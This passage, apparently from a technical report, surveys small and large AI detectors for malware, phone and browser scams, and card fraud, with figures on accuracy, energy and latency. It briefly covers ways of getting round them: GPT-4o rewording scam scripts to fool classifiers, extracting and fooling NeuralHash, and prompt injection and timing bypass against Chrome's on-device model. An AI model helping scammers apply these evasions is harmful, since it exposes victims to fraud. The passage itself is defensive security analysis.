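Much of the research on protecting models on phones and other devices is about preventing copying of the models. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, half of the defense papers cover protecting the developer's intellectual property, although only about a quarter of the attack papers describe threats to it. Only six attack papers study the adversarial attacks that no defense paper addresses, and their reported success rates range from 10% to 99%.

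Most of the defenses listed in *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), protect against theft, and the only ones it credits with protection against adversarial inputs work by concealing the model. Concealment uses some of the device's limited resources. One method reduced the extraction of a model's parameters from 99% to 53% but needed 28% more memory. Another ran a language model in a protected part of the phone's hardware, which increased the time before its answer began by 5–28%.

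Hiding the model's parameters makes white-box attacks harder, but anyone who has the product can still give it a file and see whether it raises an alarm. The model also has to work normally on the attacker's device, and Huang and colleagues point out that running it exposes information that people may use to reconstruct what the developer hid.

The survey argues that an attacker with access to a local model can't necessarily exploit the whole system, because they also have to control what the model sees. This is a good point about an app that identifies skin cancer from a photo its user has taken, but it doesn't apply to antivirus software or scam detection, where the attacker writes the file or message that the model has to judge. Most of the research the survey covers is on image models, so it provides little direct evidence about malware or scams.

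### A small detector against adaptive malware

The strongest recent case for small detectors comes from *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), in which the same person built both the malware and the detector and ran them against each other on isolated virtual machines. The malware was a small program that changed its behaviour when it detected active defenders. The detector read a log of programs starting and connecting to the network, and represented each event with eight tokens, such as the program's name, the program that launched it and the time since the previous event.

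One part of the detector is a language model with 0.88 million parameters. It learned the usual order of events from 116,000 harmless ones, and it flags events to which it assigns a low probability. Training took about three minutes on a graphics processor. At roughly 2 FLOPs per parameter per token and 8 tokens per event, scoring an event takes 2 × 880,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁷ FLOPs, which an ordinary laptop can easily do. A separate test measures how evenly a program spaces its actions. Harmless programs tend to work in bursts with long pauses between them, while the malware acted at fairly regular intervals.

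Luo reports that the system flagged 93% of the malware's activity and had a false positive rate of 3.84% after 20 minutes of calibration on a new machine. Together, these figures overstate the detector's performance, because when Luo tested what each part of the system contributed, the full version caught 93% but also flagged 24.7% of harmless events.

| Parts in use | Malware events flagged (%) | Harmless events flagged (%) |
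|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 93.0 | 24.7 |
| Everything except the timing test | 73.9 | 21.5 |
| Timing test alone | 89.7 | 9.3 |
| Language model alone | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The language model by itself flagged harmless events more often than malicious ones. The timing test divides the standard deviation of the intervals between actions by their average. Used alone, it flagged nearly as much of the malware's activity as the whole system did, and far fewer harmless events. These results are good evidence that a detector can work with very little compute when it measures the right thing, as RETVec did for email, but they do little to show that a very small language model can recognise adaptive malware.

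Even at the lower false positive rate of 3.84%, a computer that logged 10,000 harmless events a day would produce 384 false alarms daily, unless the software combined them before alerting anyone.

### Evidence from many events

Combining events is where a detector on a computer has an advantage over a mail filter that must judge one message. In another of Luo's experiments, the language model flagged 2.7% of harmless events and about 9% of the malware's. One flag therefore means little, but an unusual number of flags means a lot. If *q*ᵦ is the rate for harmless events and *q*ₐ the rate for malware, the number of events needed for a reliable verdict is about

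*N* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · *q*ᵦ(1 − *q*ᵦ) / (*q*ₐ − *q*ᵦ)²

The value of *z*₁ rises as the defender demands fewer false alarms, and *z*₂ rises as the defender demands fewer misses. For a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching the malware, they are 4.75 and 1.28, which gives an *N* of about 240. In the experiment, about 350 malware events produced about 32 flags, whereas the same number of harmless events would have produced 9 or 10. The detector could therefore identify the malware with near certainty, even when the malware's timing no longer revealed it.

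The detector can wait for more events before reaching a verdict, so the premise that defenders have a small, fixed budget for each decision fits poorly here. But malware that finishes its work in fewer than 240 events escapes detection, and the required number rises steeply as malware becomes more like ordinary software. If malware halved its excess of flags, the detector would need four times as many events.

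Luo also tested the method on public records from 500 Windows computers that professional testers had attacked in three campaigns. It flagged between 23% and 87% of the attack events on the six targeted machines, and 63% on average. It did worst against the campaign that most resembled a normal user's behaviour. The false positive rate on other machines also fell, from about 24% during the earliest campaign to 5% during the last, so detection may have dropped partly because the system flagged fewer events of every kind. It raised no false alarms on harmless events from the training period.

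### Who learns faster?

The malware improved as well. When Luo used only conventional defenses based on rules and known patterns, no version triggered an alert, so none had an advantage. Luo then let the new detector shut down whatever it found, and it stopped all nine versions. After two more rounds of changes, which included removing limits built into the original program, one version survived all three of its ten-minute runs. It completed its tasks, and the regular patrols never detected it. A separate sweep deleted some of its files but didn't stop it. Three short runs can't show how long it would last on a real network, but they do show that the 93% figure doesn't hold for every version.

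Despite this, Luo argues that the economics favour defenders. They can train on vast records of past activity without risk, while attackers have to try out each new version on a live target and may lose it. In the experiment, the attacker learned little more from a ten-minute run than whether a version had survived, while the defender could train repeatedly on 884,000 recorded events. Luo estimates that defenders learn 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Defenders can also mislead attackers with decoy computers that let malware appear to succeed, and each detector update makes some of what attackers have learned useless.

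Luo's argument depends on attackers having no private copy of the defense. Luo's malware trained on a private set of virtual machines with real security tools, so nothing of value was lost when a version failed. Criminals can do the same with any product they can install. The argument is stronger for the parts of a defense that they cannot install, including cloud models and whatever the detector has learned about a particular computer. An early version of Luo's detector, calibrated on one machine, wrongly flagged 92% of harmless events on others, because normal activity differed so much between them. The detector therefore has to be calibrated on each computer, and an attacker's copy may behave quite differently from the victim's. Attackers could still look for behavior that seems normal on almost every computer.

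In Luo's test, before the contest with the new detector, the malware stole files and arranged to keep running without setting off Microsoft Defender for Linux or three other security tools on the same machine. Luo had switched off Defender's cloud submission, so the result is little evidence of how Defender performs with the cloud models and sandbox that Microsoft relies on for difficult files. It does suggest that the software on the computer can be a weak defense by itself, which is how it has to work whenever the computer is offline.

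### Project Ire

AI agents that reverse-engineer files, working out what a program does without its source code, are at the opposite extreme from models that answer in milliseconds. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a system, announced in August 2025, in which language models use the tools of a human reverse engineer. In a test on Windows drivers, which let Windows control hardware, the system had a precision of 0.98 (98% of the files it flagged were malicious) and a recall of 0.83 (it flagged 83% of the malicious files). Project Ire also wrote the first case at Microsoft, by a human or a machine, that was strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular piece of malware from an advanced hacking group.

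Project Ire did much worse on about 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify and that would normally go to human experts. ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer* reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of only 0.26, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's new AI security tool can spot malware early* adds a false positive rate of 4%. These rates imply that about 2,200 of the files were malicious, and that Project Ire would have caught about 580 of them, missed over 1,600, and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless files.

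The system had far more compute and time per file than any detector on a laptop, and it still missed three quarters of the malware. The test used only files that other automated systems had already failed on, so the result can't be compared fairly with those of the small models. Each piece of malware it caught was a gain and saved an expert some work, and newer language models would probably catch more. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a cascade can solve every hard case by passing it to a larger model.

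False alarms would also be a problem if Microsoft ran such a system on every file. In the hard test, 89% of the alarms were correct because more than half of the files were malicious. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct at the same recall and false positive rate. The false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary files, but it would have to be far lower for most alarms to be correct. Project Ire therefore depends on the faster checks to clear most harmless files before it starts. TechRepublic's *Project Ire* reports that Microsoft plans to add the system to Defender as Binary Analyzer, and eventually wants it to detect new malware directly in a computer's memory.

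## Scam detection on phones and in browsers

Antivirus software can upload a suspicious file to a data centre, but few people would accept an app that uploaded their phone calls. A scam detector for calls therefore has to run on the phone's limited computing power and still warn the user before they read out a password or send money.

### Google's call detection

Google released Scam Detection for phone calls in November 2024, first as a test for English speakers in the United States with a Pixel 6 or later (Google, 2024). A model running on the phone checks the conversation for patterns common in scams, such as a caller who claims to work for the user's bank and asks for an urgent transfer. If it finds one, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning, and the user decides whether to hang up. The phone keeps no audio or transcript and sends neither to Google.

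Android's scam detection for phone calls is off by default, and the phone beeps during a monitored call to alert the other person. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the detector never runs on calls with the user's contacts and checks other calls only if they could be scams.

This selection saves battery and makes the alarms more reliable. Suppose 1% of all calls are scams, but 20% of the calls the detector checks are. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of scams with a false positive rate of 5%. By the earlier formula for false alarms, about 82% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it monitored every call. However, a scammer who fakes a contact's number would presumably avoid the check.

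In the early tests, the Pixel 9 used Gemini Nano, the smallest of Google's Gemini language models, and older Pixels used smaller models. Gemini Nano did better, so in 2025 Google widened the test to all English-speaking users in the United States with a Pixel 9 or later. Google's announcement gives no figures for the improvement, some of which may have come from better training. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, Pixels older than the 9 still use the smaller models and get the feature only in the United States. In the other twelve countries listed, users need a Pixel 9 or later.

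In 2026 Google extended call detection to another manufacturer's phones for the first time, starting with Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* also says that the separate detector for text messages, which is on by default, now uses a Gemini model on the newest expensive phones in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The model runs on the phone and checks texts for fake job offers and romance baiting. Google says these scams need a more capable model because the scammer manipulates the victim gradually and gives few of the usual warning signs.

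*Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a detector that caught 97% of finance scams and 98% of loan scams but only 73% of romance scams. A request for a loan fee is itself evidence of a scam, while an early message in a romance scam may be no different from one that an honest stranger would send. A larger model helps most if it can also read weeks of earlier messages, which takes more memory and energy.

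### Speed, memory and energy

In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how fast recent phones run language models and how much energy their chips use. The table shows results for a OnePlus 15, an expensive phone from 2025, running two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The AI chip is the phone's hardware for neural networks.

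| Model size and hardware | Tokens read per second | Joules per 1,000 tokens read | Tokens written per second | Joules per 1,000 tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, main processor | 300 | 15 | 56 | 97 |
| 1.5 billion, AI chip | 1,464 | 5.6 | 23 | 320 |
| 7 billion, main processor | 59 | 79 | 14 | 440 |
| 7 billion, AI chip | 1,411 | 6.9 | 17 | 400 |

The AI chip ran the larger model this fast partly because the software also rounded the model's intermediate results, which made it about 20% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

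Reading takes much less energy than writing, which suits a detector that reads a long conversation and answers with one word. Suppose a ten-minute call produces a transcript of 2,000 tokens. The smaller model could read it on the AI chip in about 1.4 seconds, using 11 joules. A battery the size of the Pixel 8's holds about 64,000 joules, so this is less than 0.02% of a charge. Converting the speech to text would take more energy.

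The model would use more time and energy if it reasoned in writing. Writing 100 tokens of reasoning after each of 60 turns in the conversation would produce 6,000 tokens. On the main processor, that would take 108 seconds and use 580 joules, or 0.9% of the battery. Older phones use a larger share of their battery. *AgentStop* (2026) cites measurements in which a model with 2 billion parameters used about 0.1% of an iPhone 14 Pro's battery per 100 tokens written, so the same reasoning would use about 6%. A user who makes several long calls a day would notice that drain.

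Memory is a tighter limit for a detector that runs in the background. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) limited a messaging app's spam check on the OnePlus 15 to 512 megabytes of memory and about 10 joules per message. Fewer than 30% of the combinations of model, compression, software and hardware they considered met both limits. In 19 of the 20 cases with similarly strict limits, the largest model that fitted had at most 0.8 billion parameters.

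On ordinary text-message spam, a small model loses little accuracy. The researchers scored models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses spam or flags harmless messages. After training for the task, a model with 360 million parameters scored 0.944 and one with 1.7 billion scored 0.961. Claude Sonnet 5, a far larger model that Anthropic runs in data centres, also scored 0.961 when given only five examples to learn from. The small models' scores may be slightly high, because the researchers used the same messages to choose between versions of these models and to score them. The scores also don't show how well the models would detect messages written to fool them.

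Cheap phones are a bigger problem. Li, Deshpande and colleagues ran a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the main processors of four phones. The model processed 309 tokens a second on the fastest phone and 3.3 on a Redmi 9A, a budget phone with 4 gigabytes of memory. At those speeds, a 100-token message would take about a third of a second on the fastest phone and 30 seconds on the Redmi. A scammer can send the same message to both, so owners of cheap phones will get the weakest protection unless the analysis runs off the phone.

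*The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) found that running a model on a Pixel 8 or an iPhone 14 used about three times as much energy per token as running it on a server that handled many requests at once. It also estimated that the phones caused five to seven times the carbon emissions, mostly because heavy use wears out the battery and people then replace the whole phone. But the provider doesn't pay for the phones' energy. A mail company has to rent more processors to run a larger model, while a phone maker can have each of a billion phones do its own checking.

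### Warning before the call ends

A detector that waits until the end of a call can use all the evidence, but by then the victim may have paid. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of early warnings in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*. They gave five large language models transcripts of real and invented Chinese phone calls and asked for a verdict after every turn. The invented calls included harmless ones that deliberately contained suspicious words.

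When the models judged the invented calls turn by turn, they caught 98–100% of the scams, but for four of the five models only 70–77% of the alarms were correct. In one harmless call about changing a flight, a model raised the alarm when the airline's agent mentioned a payment. When the models processed each whole call before deciding, at least 95% of the alarms were correct. On the real calls, at least 94% were correct even when the models judged turn by turn, so false alarms may be less of a problem in practice.

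A detector that judges every turn of a call has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each turn of a harmless call had an independent 0.5% chance of triggering one, a 60-turn call would trigger at least one 26% of the time (1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26). Verdicts on successive turns aren't independent, but the false positive rate per turn still has to be far lower than the rate the defender can accept per call.

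Shen and colleagues then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait. For two of the models, the share of alarms that were correct on the invented calls rose from 70% to 83% and 85%. Across all models and both sets of calls, the share of scams caught fell to 90–98%. These were large models in data centres, so a phone with unlimited compute would face much the same trade-off between false alarms and missed scams. It would still have to wait for the caller to say more.

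Some detectors analyse the sound of a call directly. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes one that made useful predictions before calls ended, although a more conventional network did slightly better at every stage. The detector ran faster than real time on a server, but the researchers didn't test it on a phone, and the study's English calls used scripted dialogue and synthetic voices.

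### Scam calls reworded by a language model

Phone scammers often work from scripts, which a language model can rewrite. In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) tested this on 609 transcripts of real Korean scam calls and 609 of ordinary conversations. They trained ten simple classifiers that judge a transcript by its words. Then they prompted GPT-4o to rephrase the scammer's lines, hide the obvious signs of fraud and add friendly small talk.

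The classifiers' average accuracy fell from 97.7% on the original calls to 81.4% on the reworded ones. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because the first covers both scams and ordinary calls and the second covers only scams. The classifiers missed about 19% of the reworded scams. The worst classifier's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points, to 64.5%, and the best one's fell by 3, to 95.9%. GPT-4o took 8.6 seconds to reword each transcript, at a cost of less than one cent.

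The attack could have been stronger, because GPT-4o rewrote each transcript without any feedback from the classifiers, whereas a real attacker could keep the versions that worked. But some of the rewriting may have spoiled the scam. In the paper's translated example, the original describes a fraud investigation involving the victim's bank accounts, while the new version rambles about how people use bank accounts and invites questions. That version seems unlikely to persuade many people to hand over money. Qwen2.5 fooled the classifiers more often than GPT-4o, but its rewrites often left the subject entirely. The study measured whether the new text resembled the old one, not whether it would deceive anyone. A scammer on a live call also has to respond to what the victim says, so a script can't fully control the words that reach the detector.

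As with phishing emails, simple classifiers do much better after training on reworded scams. Chang and colleagues trained four of them on 20,000 messages, a third of which were reworded scams, and the best reached 86% accuracy on a separate test set that included reworded scams. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 59% before training, even with examples in its prompt, and 87% after training on the same messages. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on reworded scams, and the much larger model added only one percentage point.

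Combining the simple classifiers with the large model raised accuracy to 90%. The system accepted the simple classifiers' result when all four agreed and otherwise sent the message to the large model. On a laptop, this cut the average time per message from 1.91 seconds to 0.83. If the simple classifiers took almost no time, those timings imply that about 43% of messages still went to the large model. That share is high for a cascade and would be a heavy load for a phone.

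No published study appears to have tested Google's detector, or any other deployed product, on reworded calls. Google paid the security company Leviathan to compare fraud protection on four phones in 2025, and the Pixel 9 Pro came first. But the comparison covered only free features that are on by default, so it presumably left out call detection. Google warns on its help page that the detector will miss some scam calls and that scammers constantly change their tactics.

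Criminals can test scam scripts against the detector by buying a Pixel, turning on the feature and reading the scripts to it from another phone. Google would not see these trials, just as antivirus vendors do not see attackers' private tests of their software. The trials would be slow, though, because the detector listens in real time. If an attack needs 1,000 trials of five minutes each, one phone would take about 83 hours and ten phones about 8. An attacker who extracted the model could test scripts much faster.

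### Chrome's check of suspicious pages

Google Chrome detects tech support scams by combining a small model on the user's computer with a verdict from Google's servers. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes the system, which Google released in May 2025. In these scams, a web page claims that the computer has a virus and urges the user to phone for help. The page may fill the screen and block the keyboard to cause panic.

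The check begins only when a page does something typical of these scams, such as using the browser function that captures key presses. Chrome then uses Gemini Nano, running on the computer, to identify features of the page such as its purpose. It sends the results to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which combines them with other information about the site. If Safe Browsing classifies the page as a likely scam, Chrome covers it with a warning.

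Chrome limits how much text the model reads and how often it may use the graphics chip. The model runs in the background, so it does not delay harmless pages, but users can briefly see and use a scam page before the verdict arrives.

The model runs locally partly because scam sites disappear quickly. Bawa and colleagues say that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so it may be gone before Google's crawlers (programs that visit and examine web pages) can reach it. Some sites also recognise crawlers and show them a harmless page. A small model in the browser reads the page the victim sees, so in these cases it has better evidence than a large model in a data centre, which would be given the harmless page.

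If a scam page never fires the trigger, Gemini Nano doesn't read it and Google's servers receive no report from Nano, so improving Nano or the server-side model doesn't help catch the page. An antivirus cascade has the same limit. Much of Chrome's code is public, so an attacker may be able to learn what fires the trigger without many experiments. But a page that avoids the trigger by not capturing the keyboard is easier to close and probably less frightening.

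The developers list two other weaknesses they were still working on, prompt injection through text on the page and "timing bypass". The latter presumably means showing the scam only after the model has read the page.

Chrome sends the local model's output to Google only for people who have chosen Enhanced Protection, which shares more data. Other users benefit when Google adds the sites it finds to its blocklist, but a site that lasts ten minutes may be gone by then. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* says that Enhanced Protection keeps people twice as safe from phishing and other scams as the standard setting. That figure covers everything the setting does, so it doesn't isolate the local model's contribution.

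### Learning from scams that the provider cannot see

Google's call detector keeps no recording, so a missed scam produces no training data. The victim may tell the police or the bank, but probably much later and without the exact words of the call. A user who notices a scam in text messages can report the conversation, which sends Google the sender's details and recent messages.

Invented examples can replace some of the missing data. Li, Deshpande and colleagues trained their 360-million-parameter spam detector on only 100 real messages, and it scored 0.637. Adding 362 messages written by a larger model raised the score to 0.935, close to the 0.944 it reached with about 4,000 mostly real messages. A company can therefore build a good detector for familiar scams without reading many private conversations. But a model that writes examples from known scams will not reliably produce examples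 of new ones, so people still have to discover new scams.

Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read end-to-end encrypted messages, but the messaging service can still look for scams using metadata, such as an account's age, how many strangers it contacts and how often they block or report it. WhatsApp said in 2019 that it banned about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, more than three quarters of them without a recent user report.

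Metadata analysis uses little compute and no phone battery, and better wording doesn't help a scammer avoid it. But it requires people to trust the service with a record of whom they talk to, and it works best against accounts that contact many people quickly. A romance scammer who writes to a few victims for months may look much like an ordinary user, unless the service can link the account to others run by the same gang.

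### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, outsiders quickly extracted and fooled a detector that Apple had designed to run on people's phones. Apple had announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse in photos that people were about to upload to iCloud. The phone would use a neural network called NeuralHash to turn each photo into a 96-bit string that, unlike an ordinary hash, was meant to stay the same when someone resized or compressed the picture. The phone would then compare this string with a list of strings from known images, encrypted so that neither the phone nor its owner could see whether a photo matched.

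Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in its phone software. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer extracted it and published instructions for doing the same. Within hours, a researcher had produced two quite different pictures with the same string, a trick that could make an innocent photo match the list. Others then showed how to alter a picture slightly so that its string changed, which could let a forbidden photo go undetected.

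Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. An account would also need about 30 matches before anyone at Apple reviewed it, and a second, secret matching system on Apple's servers would check the matches first. These measures would have made it hard to frame an innocent person, but they would not have caught pictures that escaped the first check, because the second system examined only pictures that had matched. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, after privacy groups objected strongly that governments could make Apple search for other material.

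A scam detector on a phone is vulnerable to the same kind of extraction, although a wrong match there produces only an unnecessary warning. Google could keep part of the system secret on its servers, as it does for Chrome, but the phone would then have to send Google some information about the call.

### Removing personal details before cloud analysis

At the rental price assumed earlier for mail filters, a model with 72 billion parameters could read a 2,000-token transcript of a phone call for about 0.04 cents, so compute is not what keeps large models from checking calls. A data centre could check the transcript cheaply if the phone could make it safe to share.

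In *One Size Fits All?*, Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of doing this on transcripts of Chinese calls. They tested each with four large cloud models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the range of accuracy across those models.

| What the phone sends | Accuracy of the cloud models (%) |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 96–98 |
| Transcript with names, numbers and places replaced by labels | 94–98 |
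| Summary written by a 4-billion-parameter model on the device | 86–89 |
| Counts of selected keywords | 49–83 |
| Counts of each type of personal detail | 27–53 |

Replacing personal details with labels hardly affected accuracy, because the models could still follow the caller's pressure and excuses. The researchers report that this method removed 100% of personal details, but they checked with the same kind of software that had removed them, so they would have missed any details it couldn't recognise. A conversation about an illness or a debt can also identify someone without naming them. The method relaxes the limits on model size and battery use, but the user has to trust both the software that removes the details and the company that receives the rest of the conversation.

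Small models that judged the original transcripts on their own did much worse. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters was right 62% of the time, and a Qwen3 model of the same size 70%, or 79% if it reasoned first. The published figures imply that reasoning raised the share of scams that Qwen3 caught from 50% to 100%, but also raised its false positive rate from about 10% to 43%. Gemma 3 flagged about 74% of ordinary calls, so users would probably turn it off.

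These small models had no special training on scam calls, and the results of Chang and colleagues suggest that training would have helped them a lot. Wang and colleagues say developers don't have enough good transcripts for such training. A company with more data may therefore get much better results from a model of similar size.

### Sealed cloud processing

Apple and Google have also tried to build data centres whose operators cannot read the data inside them. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. The phone encrypts each request so that only particular servers can decrypt it. Those servers are designed to delete the data after answering and to prevent Apple's staff from seeing it. Apple publishes the servers' software for outside researchers to inspect, and the phone sends data only to servers that it can cryptographically verify are running that software. In November 2025,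 Google announced Private AI Compute, a similar system that runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips. The companies introduced these systems for tasks such as writing help, suggestions and summaries, but the same design could be used to check suspicious calls.

This would remove most of the limits on memory and battery use. The phone could send a complete transcript to a large model, so a cheap phone could get the same analysis as an expensive one. It would still need a connection and have to send the text quickly enough for a warning to be useful. The user would have to trust the company's chips, the published software and the outside researchers who look for flaws in it. That requires less trust than relying on every employee with access to an ordinary server, but few users could check any of it themselves.

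Sealed processing does not help the provider learn from missed scams. If the servers keep no record of any call, the provider has no more training data than if the phone did all the processing. Attackers couldn't extract the model, but they could still use their own phones to send it one script after another. The provider of an ordinary cloud service might notice a customer testing hundreds of versions of the same scam. A provider that can't see what its customers send, or link their requests, would find this much harder to detect.

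## Fraud checks on card payments

A payment company has a fraction of a second to approve or refuse a card payment, because the shopper is waiting, whereas a phone may have several minutes to detect a scam call. But the company can compare every payment it handles with billions of earlier ones. It also finds out about many of its mistakes, because cardholders dispute payments they didn't make.

Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, allows 250 milliseconds for the whole fraud check. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that the company began using in June 2026. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but it processes payment records instead of text. It has about 6.9 billion parameters and uses about 1.7 billion of them for each task.

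### A payment in 250 milliseconds

When a payment arrives, Ant's system assembles a table of facts about it, such as the amount. It fetches the recent histories of the user, the card and the device, and looks up a stored summary of the user's links to other users. A graphics processor then runs the model, which turns all this into a risk score. Another program combines the score with fixed rules to decide whether to intervene.

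| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Fetching the histories | 50–60, typically |
| Running the model, on average | 46.66 |
| Running the model, 95% of payments | up to 55.86 |
| Running the model, 99% of payments | up to 80.16 |
| Limit for the model | 120 |
| Limit for the whole check | 250 |

Fetching the histories usually takes longer than running the model. The model could run somewhat longer, but by less than its average time suggests, because slow cases must also finish within the limit. If a larger model took 1.5 times as long on every payment, the slowest 1% would take more than 120 milliseconds.

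Cost limits these checks much less than time does. If the graphics processor costs $1 an hour to rent and handles one payment at a time, 46.66 milliseconds cost about 0.0013 cents, or $13 per million payments. The average loss from purchases with stolen card details was £132 per case in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which draws on figures from British banks. Preventing one such fraud would pay for more than ten million checks. Ant could therefore afford far more compute per payment if it could finish the work in time, for instance by using faster chips.

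### Doing the slow work in advance

Ant gets round part of the time limit by analysing the links between users before any payment arrives. It builds a graph in which each user is a point and recent transactions provide the connections. For example, two accounts might be connected because they used the same device. The model starts with a list of numbers describing each user's account, then mixes in the numbers of connected users, weighting some connections more than others. This produces a graph embedding, a numerical summary of each user and the users connected to them. An account with an ordinary history can therefore still look risky if it is linked to suspicious ones.

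Doing this during a payment would be slow. If each user had 50 connections, going two steps out would mean fetching and processing data on about 2,500 other users. Ant instead stores the finished summary, so the live system only has to look it up, and the size of the graph model has almost no effect on how long the shopper waits.

Precomputation doesn't necessarily save compute, since Ant has to prepare summaries even for users who buy nothing that day. The summaries can also be out of date. If a company updated them once a night, a morning attack could be over before the next update. Ant partly makes up for this by fetching the histories of the user, card and device live.

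Simpler models need much less time. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) timed several on an ordinary processor. XGBoost, which adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, took 0.6 milliseconds per payment. An LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, took 4.2 milliseconds, and a graph network took 28.4. Uddin recommends using XGBoost for live decisions and running the graph network overnight. Ant's model takes nearly 80 times as long as XGBoost did in this test, but the comparison is rough because the hardware differed.

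XGBoost's performance also declined less over time than the LSTM's. Uddin trained the models on the earliest three quarters of a public dataset of 590,540 payments and tested them on the rest. XGBoost had a 90.0% chance of scoring a random fraudulent payment as riskier than a random legitimate one, almost the same as when training and test payments came from the same period. The LSTM's figure fell from 92.1% to 85.8%. The result needs confirmation, because some of the paper's other figures for XGBoost contradict each other, but it is a reason to retrain neural networks often.

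### What the larger model gained

Ant compared its new model with XGBoost and an earlier neural network between June and October 2026, assigning payments to the three at random. For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without intervening. The researchers later checked what share of the fraud was in the 0.5% of payments that each model had scored as riskiest. The share was 29.79% for the new model, 16.52% for the earlier network and 7.39% for XGBoost.

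In the second stage, each model could act on 0.5% of payments. As a share of successful payments, the value of chargebacks (payments that banks reverse after a cardholder complains) was 28% lower with the new model than with XGBoost. This is consistent with the fourfold rise in detection in the first stage, where XGBoost missed about 93% of the fraud and the new model about 70%, a drop in missed fraud of about a quarter. Across all the payment businesses in the test, losses after recoveries were 37.88% lower.

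The 0.5% limit exists because interventions annoy honest customers, and it is why even the best model missed most of the fraud. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, as assumed earlier, the new model's 500 flags per 100,000 payments would include about 30 frauds and 470 false alarms.

The new model improved because it had both more compute and more evidence. In a separate test on a sample of payments, Han and colleagues removed each kind of evidence in turn. The table shows the share of fraud among the riskiest 0.5% of payments.

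| Evidence in use | Fraud found (%) |
|---|---|
| Histories, links and table of facts | 10.1 |
| Histories and table of facts | 5.5 |
| Histories and links | 4.4 |
| Links and table of facts | 1.8 |
| Table of facts alone | 0.3 |

With only the table of facts, the model did no better than picking payments at random, which would find 0.5% of the fraud. Results varied a lot between training runs, but histories clearly mattered most. The model also found 83% of the fraud in 24 million synthetic payments from IBM within the same limit. This was nearly three times its result on live payments, so detection rates on synthetic data can be very misleading.

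Pretraining the model also helped, and it adds no delay to a payment. The sequence part of the model was first trained on customer histories without fraud labels to match the beginning of a history with a summary of what the customer did next. Ant then trained the model to recognise fraud on AlipayHK, its Hong Kong payment service, which had only 732 labelled frauds. The pretrained model found 28% of the fraud within the 0.5% limit using a tenth of the labels, while an identical model without pretraining found 10% using all of them.

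### Card testing

Thieves who buy stolen card numbers in bulk don't know which cards still work. They find out by card testing, as described in Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*. A script submits many card numbers to an online shop and records which ones the bank accepts. Some testers make small payments that cardholders may overlook. Others only save the card to a customer account, because this usually doesn't appear on the cardholder's statement. The thieves then use the working cards or sell them.

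A single test can look exactly like an honest purchase, since ordinary customers also buy cheap things and mistype their card numbers. But many tests together can raise the share of payments that banks refuse. Suppose banks normally refuse 5% of a shop's payments. Out of 200 payments, the shop would expect about 10 refusals, usually give or take about 3. If banks refuse 60 of the next 200, chance can't explain the increase, even if no payment looks odd alone.

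A careful tester could instead submit one bad card at each of 60 shops. If each shop handles 200 payments and normally refuses 10, it would see 11 refusals, which is much less noticeable. A company that processes payments for all 60 shops could still notice that the extra refusals came from one device or used similar email addresses, evidence that no individual shop has.

Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, announced a large payments model in 2025, trained on tens of billions of transactions. The model judges each payment by the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and merchant, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. It raised detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses from 59% to 97%. Stripe's earlier, specialised models had already reduced card testing by 80% over two years.

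Stripe's announcement gives no false positive rate, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from stricter decisions. The Stack reports that the model did about as well as the older systems, or slightly worse, for Stripe's smaller users, and that most of its training data predates attackers' use of AI. Card testers who use AI to vary their names, amounts and timing may be harder to spot, though they still need to try a large number of cards.

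Stripe also recommends measures that use very little compute, such as limiting how many customer accounts one internet address can create. A shop can require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for scripts, only after the first payment from an address. This is a more practical version of requiring email senders to do extra computation, because most honest customers never have to solve a puzzle.

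### An attacker that learns from refusals

Someone who already has working cards can also test which purchases pass the fraud check. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that succeed. The program chooses details of a purchase, such as the amount, and is told only whether the system approves it.

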